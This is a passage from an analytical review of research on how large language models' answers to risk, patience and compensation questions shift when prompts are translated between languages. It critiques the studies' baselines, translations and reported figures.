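- **Two hiking paths:** Path A has a 15% chance of bad weather and path B an 85% chance of good weather. The correct answer is that they are the same.

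Pantana and colleagues scored each answer as correct or incorrect, and as human-like if it matched the most common answer among the people. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Question | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 41.1% | 21.4% | 98.2% |
| Julia's possessions | 48.2% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Two hiking paths | 66% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly between languages (p = 0.947), but there was almost no variation in the scores for language to explain. It answered the first question correctly 55 times out of 56 and never answered the other two correctly. On the hiking question it chose path B every time in every language.

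The scoring also hid a difference between languages, because it treated two different incorrect answers as the same. When asked about Julia, GPT-4 chose the house and bike in all 18 Spanish runs and 63% of the Italian runs, but chose the house and motorbike in 7 of the 11 English runs. Measuring the translation change rate would have shown this difference.

GPT-3.5's scores did depend on language (p = 0.002), mostly because of the word-frequency question. It answered that correctly in 61.1% of Spanish runs, 3.7% of Italian runs and none of the English runs. But the question varies in difficulty between languages. "No" also means "not" in Spanish, and in the text collections it is about 20 times as common as "yes", compared with about 13 times in English and less than twice in Italian. This may explain the higher Spanish score better than any difference in bias.

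The hiking question is also a weak test of framing. It shows both descriptions side by side, so it measures whether a model recognises them as equivalent, not whether its choice would change if it saw only one. It then asks "Which option do you choose?", so a model has to pick a path even if it recognises that both are equally good. Path B always had the positive wording, so a preference for the second option would look the same as a framing effect. The results are therefore no evidence that gain and loss wording had equal effects in the three languages, even for models from 2024.

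## Two hundred investment questions translated from Chinese to English

In *Are Large Language Models Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models 200 multiple-choice questions about money and risk, both in Chinese and in English translation. Between a quarter and two thirds of the answers changed with the language, depending on the model.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because developers replaced the models long ago. It was also a small part of a Fudan University study, which was mainly about whether models judge the same business news differently when the company's name changes. But Zhou and colleagues published enough figures to show what readers can and can't learn from a translation change rate.

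### Three attitudes to risk

The questions came from 40 scenarios on subjects such as careers, farming, property and sport. Each question had a risk-averse, a risk-neutral and a risk-loving option. To construct these, Zhou and colleagues used expected utility theory, in which a person values an option by the average utility u of its possible outcomes x. They approximated this average as

E[u(x)] ≈ u(E[x]) + ½ u″(E[x]) Var(x)

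Here E[x] is the average outcome, Var(x) is the variance (how widely the outcomes are spread), and u″ is the curvature of the utility function. If all the options have the same average outcome, they differ only in the last term. A risk-averse person, whose u″ is negative, prefers the option with the least variance, while a risk-loving person, whose u″ is positive, prefers the one with the most. For a risk-neutral person u″ is zero, so the variance makes no difference.

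In the only question printed in full, the model has 10,000 yuan to invest in three stocks. Stock 1 has an even chance of gaining 15% or losing 7%, which averages 4%. Stocks 2 and 3 are also expected to return 4%, with almost no fluctuation for stock 2 and a fluctuation of 3% for stock 3.

| Option | Average gain | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| A: 80% in stock 1, 20% in stock 2 | 400 yuan | 880 yuan |
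| B: 20% in stock 3, 80% in stock 2 | 400 yuan | about 60 yuan |
| C: any mix of the three | 400 yuan | depends on the mix |

Under the variance rule, option A counts as risk-loving, B as risk-averse and C as risk-neutral. The label for C is doubtful because a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer C to the others, and a cautious investor could choose C and then put everything into stock 2.

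The prompt told the model that it had a consistent risk preference, asked it to choose by intuition, and allowed only a single letter as the answer. A model without a separate thinking step therefore could not work out the averages first.

### How many answers changed

Fifteen of the 17 models were developed mainly for Chinese, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The totals in the table are the numbers of risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-loving choices, in that order. Zhou and colleagues report the totals and the share of answers that changed. The last two columns are calculated from the totals.

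| Model | Totals in Chinese | Totals in English | Answers changed | Net shift | Change expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 118 / 41 / 41 | 128 / 39 / 33 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 54.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 100 / 18 / 82 | 99 / 28 / 73 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-4 | 88 / 32 / 80 | 92 / 39 / 69 | 28.0% | 5.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen-max | 74 / 89 / 37 | 99 / 62 / 39 | 28.5% | 13.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 / 35 / 111 | 56 / 27 / 117 | 33.0% | 4.0% | 57.6% |
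| Xuanyuan-70B | 99 / 24 / 77 | 90 / 20 / 90 | 36.0% | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 95 / 27 / 78 | 106 / 24 / 70 | 42.0% | 5.5% | 59.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 71 / 70 / 59 | 81 / 63 / 56 | 43.5% | 5.0% | 66.3% |
| ChatGLM3-Turbo | 98 / 45 / 57 | 62 / 85 / 53 | 46.5% | 20.0% | 67.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 76 / 76 / 48 | 73 / 78 / 49 | 48.5% | 1.5% | 65.4% |
| FinQwen | 65 / 42 / 93 | 101 / 46 / 53 | 49.0% | 20.0% | 66.4% |
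| ChatGLM2-6B | 73 / 13 / 114 | 101 / 23 / 76 | 51.0% | 19.0% | 59.2% |
| Xuanyuan-13B | 83 / 26 / 91 | 106 / 13 / 81 | 51.5% | 11.5% | 58.7% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 76 / 16 / 108 | 61 / 39 / 100 | 54.5% | 11.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen-72B | 81 / 79 / 40 | 85 / 45 / 70 | 56.0% | 17.0% | 66.9% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 67 / 35 / 98 | 67 / 58 / 75 | 59.0% | 11.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 52 / 46 / 102 | 112 / 15 / 73 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 65.1% |

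On average, 43.6% of answers changed, but the net shift was only 11.3% because many changes cancelled out. The clearest example is InternLM2-20B, which changed 97 of its 200 answers, although moving just 3 answers would make its Chinese totals match its English ones. A researcher who compared only those totals would conclude that translation hardly affected the model. Baichuan2-7B changed 118 answers but chose the risk-averse option 67 times in each language.

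Qwen-14B's risk-averse choices, however, rose from 52 to 112, which is hard to explain by random variation. The model changed 130 answers. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, the risk-averse total would typically have moved by about 11 (the square root of 130) or less, but it moved by 60. By the same test, ChatGLM3-Turbo, FinQwen, ChatGLM2-6B, Qwen-max and Qwen-72B also shifted by more than three times the typical random amount. Something that differed between the Chinese and English runs must have changed these models' overall leanings.

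Eleven models chose the risk-averse option more often in English than in Chinese, five chose it less often, and one chose it equally often. The average share of risk-averse choices rose from 40% in Chinese to 45% in English, but ChatGLM3-Turbo's fell from 49% to 31%.

Larger models were not reliably more stable either. The translation change rate was 42% for Qwen-7B, 65% for Qwen-14B and 56% for Qwen-72B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. FinQwen, a version of Qwen-14B with extra training on financial text, changed fewer answers than the original.

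### How much change would chance produce?

A rate of 65% means little without knowing how high it could reasonably have been. One way to find out is to imagine shuffling a model's English answers among the 200 questions. The totals would stay the same, but an English answer would no longer have any connection to the Chinese answer beside it. If p_k is the share of answers of type k in Chinese and q_k is the share in English, the two would then disagree at a rate of

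1 − Σ p_k q_k

For Qwen-14B, this gives an expected rate of 1 − (0.26 × 0.56 + 0.23 × 0.075 + 0.51 × 0.365), or 65.1%, and the observed rate was 65.0%. The model's Chinese answer to a question was therefore no more likely to match its English answer to the same question than its English answer to a random question.

GLM-4 changed 28.0% of its answers after translation, compared with 62.8% expected by chance. Its choices must have depended on something that stayed the same in translation, such as the content of the questions. The same is true to some degree of most of the other models, but it is unclear for the two Baichuan2 models, whose rates are 5 to 6 points below chance. With 200 questions, a gap of that size could be luck.

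GPT-4 had the lowest translation change rate, partly because it chose the risk-averse option so often in both languages that many answers would have matched by chance. Relative to chance, ChatGLM3-6B was just as stable, since each model changed about 43% as many answers as shuffling would.

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) uses a simpler baseline for questions with four answers. A model that guesses at random gives the same answer in three languages with probability (1/4)², or about 6%. The baseline based on totals suits investment questions better, because a model with a strong overall preference for one kind of option will give matching answers more often than a random guesser.

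Both baselines estimate how often answers would differ if the question had no influence on the choice, which is roughly the most disagreement to expect. They do not show how many changes translation caused. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often answers differ when the same prompt is repeated, which is the least disagreement to expect.

### What the experiment did not control

Without repeated runs in Chinese, nobody can tell how many of the answers would have changed without translation. Suppose a model chooses its most likely option with a probability of two thirds on every question, and each of the other two with a probability of one sixth. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 1 − (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36) = 50% of the time. That is slightly more often than InternLM2-20B's answers changed after translation, so random variation alone could explain its result. If InternLM2-20B almost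 always gave the same answers when rerun in Chinese, nearly all of its 97 changes would need another explanation.

The order of the options is another problem. Zhou and colleagues randomized it to reduce the effect of a preference for one letter, but they don't state whether each question kept its order after translation. This could bias the result either way:

- If the order stayed the same, a model that always answered A would have a translation change rate of zero and look perfectly consistent.
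- If they shuffled the options again, the same model would choose a different kind of option two thirds of the time.

If a weaker preference for one letter settled only a third of the questions, reshuffling the options would still change about 22% of all answers, nearly GPT-4's whole rate. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites work in which models' choices between two investments varied with the order of the options. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports that the order of the choices also significantly influenced how experienced American investors answered questions about their risk tolerance.

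Zhou and colleagues also report no check of the translations, though their sample question suggests one was needed. In both languages, the question introduces "two stocks A and B" but then describes three stocks numbered 1 to 3, and A and B are also the letters of two answers. The printed English omits the letter A before the first answer and translates option C as "Three stocks can be matched arbitrarily", which is less clear than the Chinese. This English version may have been written only for readers of the paper. If the models were given it, some may have changed their answers because the question was harder to follow than in Chinese.

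Translations are difficult to check. A common method is to translate the text back and compare the result with the original. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) did this for prompts asking for personal advice, and only 178 of 600 Chinese prompts reached a similarity of at least 0.95. That standard is strict, since a good translation can fail it when the back-translation uses different words. Still, a researcher can't assume that 200 machine translations are equivalent to the originals.

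### Did the models recognise the cautious option?

The study indirectly tests whether the models understood the questions. Zhou and colleagues asked the 200 questions again with the instruction "You are a risk-averse person". A model that picked at random would choose the risk-averse option about 67 times, and one that understood the questions and followed the instruction would choose it nearly every time.

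| Model | Risk-averse choices, no instruction | Risk-averse choices, with instruction | Answers changed by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 118 | 181 | 23.5% |
| GLM-4 | 88 | 178 | 28.0% |
| Qwen-max | 74 | 169 | 28.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 81 | 160 | 56.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 52 | 134 | 65.0% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 100 | 107 | 25.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 67 | 76 | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 75 | 33.0% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 73 | 70 | 51.0% |

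GPT-4, GLM-4 and Qwen-max could evidently identify the cautious option, and they were also among the most stable after translation. Baichuan2-7B, GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2-6B did little better than random guessing, perhaps because they ignored the instruction or failed to recognise the safe option. Their answers probably do not express an attitude to risk, so a change in those answers is weak evidence of a change in attitude.

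The two larger Qwen models were exceptions. They followed the instruction fairly well but changed more than half of their answers after translation, so poor understanding of the Chinese questions probably does not explain their results. They may have understood the English versions less well, or they may have been more willing to take risks in one language than in the other. Giving them the same instruction in English would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

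GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM3-6B, by contrast, barely responded to the instruction, yet their answers were much more consistent across languages than chance would produce. They may have reacted to some feature of the options other than risk. A preference for one letter could explain the consistency if the options kept their order in translation. However, both models chose the risk-neutral option so rarely that the letters would also have to be unevenly distributed among the three types of option. A low translation change rate therefore doesn't always indicate good judgement.

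### Later experiments with better baselines

Zhou and colleagues write in the 2025 version of their paper that they translated the questions or rewrote them with the same meaning, but they report results only for translation. A comparison with questions reworded in Chinese would have shown how many answers change when the wording changes but the language doesn't.

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) made this comparison for a different task. Kumar tested ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on 362 short English contexts, each with one continuation that fitted a social stereotype and one that went against it. Kumar calculated which continuation each model gave a higher probability in the original English, in English reworded by translating it into another language and back, and in translations into seven languages. The models typically kept the same preference on 70% of items after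 rewording and on 58% after translation into Chinese.

Rewording alone changed about 30% of the preferences, and translation into Chinese changed about 42%. Kumar read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so none of this was random variation between runs. If investment questions behave similarly, much of the change that Zhou and colleagues measured might have appeared after any rewrite, even one that stayed in Chinese. The tasks are very different, though, so Kumar's figures can't simply be subtracted from theirs.

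Kumar also tested whether bad translations were responsible. Kumar removed 37 translations in which the two continuations had become identical, mostly because the target language doesn't mark gender in its pronouns. Among the remaining 2,497, imperfect translations changed the models' average scores more than faithful ones did. But the faithful ones still changed them nearly as much as the whole set did, and preserved individual scores only slightly better. Translation errors therefore made the problem worse but weren't its main cause.

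Kumar's results also suggest that differences between languages can be stable. When Kumar reworded items within the same language, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. The correlation between scores on the English items and scores on their translations averaged only 0.23. The models seem to have had fairly consistent preferences in Hindi and Spanish that differed from their preferences in English. Kumar ran the rewording check only in those two languages, so we don't know whether the same is true of Chinese.

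Random sampling can hide an effect of language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares how consistently AI agents that use tools act within one language and across languages. The gap in consistency was 0.086 with random sampling and 0.207 without it. Removing the randomness made the agents much more consistent within one language but hardly changed their consistency across languages. A study that runs models at a high temperature and subtracts the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt may therefore underestimate how much the models' preferred choices differ between languages.

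Translation can change far fewer answers in newer models than in those of 2024, at least on questions with a right answer. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four models 419 pairs of responses, in English and in Chinese, and asked which response in each pair followed an instruction better. The table shows how often a model's choice changed after translation, with the responses in the same order, and how often it changed in English when only the order was reversed.

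| Model | Changed after translation into Chinese | Changed after reversing the order in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Translation changed about as many verdicts as reversing the order did. A different option order in the investment study could therefore have an effect as large as translation, which makes the missing information about order more serious. The changes Yin found were not all random, though, since all four models were less accurate in Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.8%. An automatic check flagged 19 of the translated items as risky, but leaving them out lowered the change rates by only about one percentage point.

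Yin ran the models at temperature 0 and did not repeat identical prompts, so even these figures lack a same-prompt baseline. They also don't show that translation now matters less for investment advice. A capable model can find the right answer to a question in both languages when there is one, but the investment questions have none, because the best choice depends on how much risk the investor wants. *Behavioral Economics of AI* similarly finds, in a broad set of economic experiments, that large, advanced models often give rational answers to questions about beliefs, but that their answers to questions about preferences become more like people's.

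A good repeat of the investment study would not be expensive. A model would answer 200 questions in two languages, with the three options in all six orders and each prompt run twice, for a total of 4,800 answers. Adding a reworded Chinese version would bring the total to 7,200.

### The figures for losses

Zhou and colleagues also asked the same 17 models questions about losses, but these were not rewritten versions of the gain questions. They used scenarios such as car insurance and gambling, so any difference between the two sets could come from the topics and can't be counted as a wording gap.

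The 2025 version of the paper reports 300 questions, 200 about gains and 100 about losses. Every model's totals in the translation results add up to 200, so these results appear to cover only the gain questions.

A more serious problem concerns the results themselves. These are the shares of risk-averse choices for five of the models:

| Model | Gain questions | Loss questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
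| GPT-4 | 59.0% | 84.0% | 25.0 |
| GLM-4 | 44.0% | 69.0% | 25.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 38.0% | 63.0% | 25.0 |
| FinQwen | 32.5% | 57.5% | 25.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.0% | 51.0% | 25.0 |

The difference is exactly 25.0 points in all 17 models, and the 2025 version repeats these figures. Separate measurements would not match this exactly, because even if every model were truly 25 points more cautious about losses, the limited number of questions would scatter the measured differences by about 6 points in either direction.

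Eight of the 17 loss figures also end in .5, as FinQwen's does, although a single run on 100 questions can give only whole percentages. Averaging two runs could explain the halves, but not the constant difference. A spreadsheet error or a calculation that the paper doesn't describe could produce such figures. Unless Zhou and colleagues explain them, the loss figures can't count as independent evidence about how the models treat losses.

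This also removes the support for their finding that GPT-4 showed pronounced loss aversion. The finding was doubtful anyway, because caution in choices between losses is not the same as loss aversion.

The translation results don't have this pattern. They also pass a simple consistency check, since no model's net shift is larger than its translation change rate. The results for the risk-averse instruction have a smaller discrepancy, with a separate list giving 13 of the models a share half a point or one point lower than their totals imply. Differences that small would not affect any conclusion about translation, but the raw answers would be a better basis for a reanalysis than the published tables.

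### Should a translation effect be called framing?

Zhou and colleagues call the changes after translation a "pronounced Framing Effect". They define framing as "different descriptions of an objectively identical problem" leading to different judgements, and a faithful translation fits that definition. There is also a practical argument for using the word this broadly. Someone who asks about an investment in Chinese and gets different advice than a friend got in English has the same complaint as a patient whose advice depended on whether a leaflet gave survival or death rates.

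But the definition requires the two problems to be identical, and the study doesn't show that they are. If a translator drops an option's letter or makes an option vaguer, the model is answering a different question. Kumar connects this difficulty to measurement invariance, the principle in psychology that scores on two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. A model that recognises the cautious option in Chinese but not in English fails this condition even when the translation is perfect. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* uses the term "linguistic framing", but it also suggests that a model with inadequate training in a language may misrepresent people's decisions, which is an explanation based on the model's ability rather than on how the problem is framed.

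The word also suggests the wrong cause, because translating an investment question leaves gains as gains and does not move the reference point. The results don't suggest a shared mechanism either, since some models become more cautious in English and others less cautious.

A different answer in another language may also be appropriate. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models generally expressed more stigma about mental illness when prompted in Chinese. It argues that such differences may partly reflect a language's social and cultural context and should not be dismissed as noise. This argument is weaker for the investment questions, because they state the amounts and returns and ask only for a preference. Chinese-speaking investors may on average want a different level of risk, but that would justify a general shift in one direction,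 not InternLM2-20B's 97 changes, which almost completely cancelled out.

"Translation effect" is therefore the safer name, though even that assumes that repeated runs and a fixed option order have ruled out other causes. If careful checks also show that the two versions are equivalent and that the model understands both, the result is a violation of description invariance. It would still be useful to reserve "framing" for gain and loss wording, because the remedies differ. Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure is a remedy for gain and loss wording, but it doesn't help when the language has changed. The closest equivalent for translation would be to put every question into one language before the model answers. This would make the model's choices more uniform, but it would also pass on any translation mistakes.

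## Lotteries, waiting and compensation in Chinese, English and other languages

The translation change rates on the investment questions count changed answers, but they don't measure how far a model's attitude moved. Other experiments measure the attitude itself, such as how strongly a model avoids risk, how often it waits for a larger reward, or how much money it requires before it makes a user wait. These measurements can show whether changing the prompt language shifts different models in the same direction.

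### Predicting what people in Hong Kong and Nanjing would choose

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* uses lottery surveys that people had answered in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and told them to answer the same lottery questions in the role of that person. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, where most people had taken the survey in Chinese, the researchers prompted the models separately in English and Chinese.

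They measured caution with a standard formula called constant relative risk aversion, in which the utility of receiving an amount x is

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

A person with r = 0 is risk-neutral, one with a positive r is risk-averse, and one with a negative r is risk-seeking. (At r = 1, the logarithm of x replaces the formula.) The aversion is called "constant" and "relative" because multiplying every amount by the same factor doesn't change the person's choice.

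One Hong Kong question offered 800 for certain or an even chance of 50 or 2,000. The gamble pays 1,025 on average, so a risk-neutral person takes it. At r = 0.5, the utility of x is 2√x. The gamble then has an expected utility of (14.1 + 89.4) / 2 ≈ 51.8, and the certain 800 has a utility of 56.6, so the person takes the 800. The switch from the gamble to the 800 happens at an r of about 0.33.

The Hong Kong survey had nine questions of this kind. The Nanjing survey had ten, each with a choice between a gamble that paid 2 or 1.60 and a riskier one that paid 3.85 or 0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first question to 100% in the last. The table gives the average estimates of r and, for each, the number of riskier choices that a person with that r would make, calculated from the formula.

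| | r, Hong Kong | Riskier choices out of 9 | r, Nanjing | Riskier choices out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.765 | 3 | 0.130 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, English | 1.620 | 0 | 0.357 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 1.654 | 0 | 0.951 | 3 |
| o1-mini, English | 0.509 | 5 | 0.229 | 5 |
| o1-mini, Chinese | 0.390 | 5 | 0.250 | 5 |

In all four comparisons, the Chinese prompt moved the estimate further from the real respondents, even though Chinese was closer to the language of the original surveys. The researchers suggest that the models learned mostly from English text and so missed linguistic and cultural cues in Chinese.

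But only one of the four shifts is large. GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, enough to change two of a typical respondent's ten choices. The other three shifts would not change any of those choices, although they may reflect changed answers for some of the simulated people. If language were equally likely to move each estimate toward or away from the real respondents, all four would move away one time in sixteen.

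Chinese prompts also shifted o1-mini in different directions, making it less cautious about Hong Kong and slightly more cautious about Nanjing. Both shifts moved it away from the real respondents because it had started below the Hong Kong figure and above the Nanjing one. The researchers call o1-mini the more robust model, which is true for Nanjing, but in Hong Kong its r changed by 0.119, compared with 0.034 for GPT-4o.

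GPT-4o may appear stable in Hong Kong only because of the questions used. Any respondent with risk aversion (r) above about 1.36 would take the certain amount in all nine questions, so the survey could hardly detect any extra caution in Chinese.

### Why a small push can matter in one survey and not in another

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offers a useful way to think about such uneven shifts, although it did not test languages. It shows that a model picks its next token by a rule with the same form as the formula Ge and colleagues fitted to lottery choices, with the model's internal score for each answer in place of the option's value. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a translation raises the score of answer A by 0.5 relative to answer B. If the model was indifferent, the probability of A rises from 50% to 62%. If A's score was already 4 higher than B's, the probability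 rises only from 98.2% to 98.9%. The paper's tests varied the position of the options and added irrelevant ones. In these tests, the strength of a model's preferences was much less stable than their order, and this became visible only near indifference.

The Nanjing questions raise the chance of the higher prize in small steps, so a model is probably nearly indifferent on some of them. A modest effect of language could therefore move the point at which GPT-4o switches to the riskier gamble. The same effect would not show in the Hong Kong results if GPT-4o strongly preferred the certain amount in every question.

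### Can the Nanjing shift be put down to language?

Random variation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers simulated each answer three times and kept the majority choice, and the Nanjing estimate averages over 145 simulated people with ten questions each. But they do not report how often the three runs disagreed, and taking the majority exaggerates differences. If a model makes the safe choice in 60% of runs in one language and 40% in the other, the majority choice is safe about 65% and 35% of the time, so a 20-point difference grows to about 30 points.

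The translation is a bigger problem, because the researchers translated the Chinese prompt from the English one and report no back-translation or comparison with a second Chinese wording. The sample prompt they print is in simplified characters, which are standard in Nanjing but not in Hong Kong. So the Nanjing result shows that GPT-4o reacted to this Chinese prompt, but another translation might have had a smaller effect.

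Predicting what a person will choose also differs from advising that person. A prediction is correct if it matches what the respondent chose, and by that standard GPT-4o's extreme caution about Hong Kong was a mistake. Advice can't be judged this way, because an adviser may expect someone to gamble and still recommend against it. Fish and colleagues found that models' own lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was, which is another reason not to read these estimates as a measure of advice.

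The prompt named the respondent's city in both languages, so switching to Chinese gave GPT-4o almost no new information about the person. This rules out the possibility that its two descriptions differed because they were about different people. Both were about the people of Nanjing, so they can't both be accurate.

### A smaller reward soon or a larger one later

Language might also affect patience. Some languages require speakers to mark the future, as English does in "I will go to the cinema tomorrow". Others let them use the present tense, as German does in "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino" ("I go to the cinema tomorrow"). The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that speakers of the second kind of language, which includes Mandarin, save more and plan further ahead. One proposed reason is that the future feels less remote when it shares a tense with the present.

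Goli and Singh (2023), in *Language, Time Preferences, and Consumer Behavior*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5. They offered it 1,000 tokens (an invented currency) in one month or a larger amount between 1 and 36 months after that. The larger amount was

1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12)

where d is the extra delay in months and i is a yearly interest rate between 5% and 200%. They used nine delays, seven interest rates and 22 languages, and ran each combination 100 times with the order of the options balanced. In the published version, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), they added GPT-4, with 10 runs per combination. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

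| | GPT-3.5 chose the later reward | GPT-4 chose the later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 37.2% | 29% |
| Russian | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Average of 22 languages | 22% | 16% |

Random variation can't explain the difference between Malay and Russian. Each per-language figure for GPT-3.5 is based on 6,300 answers and has a standard error of at most about 0.6 points. Even for GPT-4, with 630 answers per language, the 24-point difference is about twelve times its standard error.

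The evidence about the future tense is much weaker. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward in 23.2% of runs in the ten languages that need no future marker, and 2.8 percentage points less often in the other twelve. Mandarin is in the first group, but the group average is a poor guide to Mandarin because the group also includes Malay, at 37.2%.

Goli and Singh report the 2.8-point difference as statistically significant. Their calculation treats each combination of language, delay and interest rate as separate evidence, but the claim is about languages, and there are only 22. The languages range from 6.6% to 37.2%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. If so, randomly splitting them into groups of ten and twelve would typically produce a difference of about 3.4 points.

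GPT-4 was also more patient in languages that don't require a future marker, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step. However, the two models ranked the individual languages quite differently, which Goli and Singh call concerning for anyone who wants to use models to measure preferences.

### Patience that ignores the reward

Goli and Singh also found that GPT-3.5 did not weigh the reward against the delay. For a 36-month delay, the later reward ranged from 1,157 tokens at 5% interest to 27,000 at 200%. A person would be far more willing to wait for the second amount, but GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about equally often across the interest rates. It was able to compare amounts, since it picked the larger one 74% of the time when both arrived on the same date. Goli and Singh call these preferences lexicographic, meaning that GPT-3.5 compared the dates first and the amounts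 only if the dates were the same.

GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh could estimate a yearly discount rate δ for it. They assume that a reward R after m months is worth

R / (1 + δ)^(m/12)

At δ = 2, a token in a year is worth a third of a token today. A person who followed this formula would take the later reward whenever the interest rate was higher than δ, however long the delay. The 95% confidence interval for δ was 1.72 to 1.95 in the languages that don't require a future marker and 1.95 to 2.21 in the others. Step-by-step reasoning lowered δ in both groups and made the two intervals overlap.

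Human experiments over similar periods found rates below 1. When Goli and Singh replaced the tokens with Danish kroner and asked in Danish, GPT-4's rate was about 1.29, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for people in Denmark. A model can therefore show the same small difference between groups of languages as people do, even when its choices are otherwise very different from theirs.

Newer models seem to err in the opposite direction, by being more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave a standard questionnaire about delayed rewards to several models, including Gemini and Claude. It estimates k, which in the usual formula makes a reward A after D days worth A / (1 + kD). Gemini and Claude both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people, so $100 in a year would be worth about $63 today to the models and $17 to the people.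 The questionnaire differs from Goli and Singh's test and may have been in the models' training data, but we clearly can't assume that current models are as impatient as GPT-3.5.

The gap between Malay and Russian may come from the translations of the prompt rather than from the languages themselves. A poor Russian translation could make the later reward sound less certain or less attractive, which would bias all 6,300 Russian answers. Repeated runs reduce random variation but would not remove this bias.

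### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to that of a user who relies on a model. They told six models to act as an assistant that makes decisions for a user. The user has arrived at an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting longer. The model must accept or decline the offer in one word.

For a wait of 60 minutes, they tried 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000 and asked about each five times at temperature 1. They then fitted a curve to the answers to find the amount at which the model accepts half the time, which they call the price of the inconvenience. They repeated this in Chinese, French and Dutch, and with several changes to the English prompt. In one of these, the user asks for help in the first person instead of the prompt describing "the user". The prices in euros were:

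| Model | English | Chinese | French | Dutch | English, first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | over 1,000 | 6.14 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.26 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.41 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 4.76 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | over 1,000 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | 2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 5.94 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 6.74 |

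In English, Llama accepted an hour's wait for about €1, but in Chinese even €1,000, the largest amount tested, was not enough. All six models required more money in French and Dutch than in English. In Chinese, four required more, while GPT-4o and Claude required less. GPT-4o's decrease could be due to chance, but the amount Claude required fell by almost half, many times the margin of error.

Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models used the language as a clue to the local cost of living. They think the pattern does not clearly support this, because prices often rose sharply in languages that don't suggest a more expensive country.

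The last column of the table shows the effect of switching to the first person in English, a baseline that the lottery and patience experiments lack. For Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, this switch changed the price more than translation into Chinese did, and for Claude it changed the price nearly as much. Much of the apparent effect of Chinese in these four models could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. In one case, Cedro and colleagues found that changing a single space turned Gemini's answer from yes to no, even at temperature 0.

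Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 through seven changes to the English prompt, including the first-person version, a request for reasoning, and appointments with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Its jump to more than €1,000 in Chinese is far outside that range, so something about the Chinese prompt must have caused it. Mixtral's jump is harder to interpret because its price in English already varied from €0.55 to €31.98.

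Even for Llama, the higher prices may be due to the particular translation. Cedro and colleagues report no check of their translations, and a translator must make choices that English leaves open. For example, their Chinese and French prompts address the model with a polite "you", while the Dutch prompt uses the informal one. Politeness alone can't explain the higher prices, since they rose in Dutch too, but other such choices could matter.

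It is also doubtful that Llama valued the user's time more in Chinese. A model that answers "no" to nearly every offer will appear to have a price above €1,000, regardless of how it would judge the trade-off if it reasoned about it. Cedro and colleagues found a related problem in English, where most of the models rejected or undervalued money for no inconvenience in at least one scenario. Asking for reasoning reduced this. Llama could be tested by asking it in Chinese whether the assistant should decline the offer. If it still answered "no", its price in the original test would reflect a habit of saying no. A second, independent Chinese translation would show whether the effect comes from the language or from one prompt.

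## Whether Chinese prompts bring out Chinese attitudes

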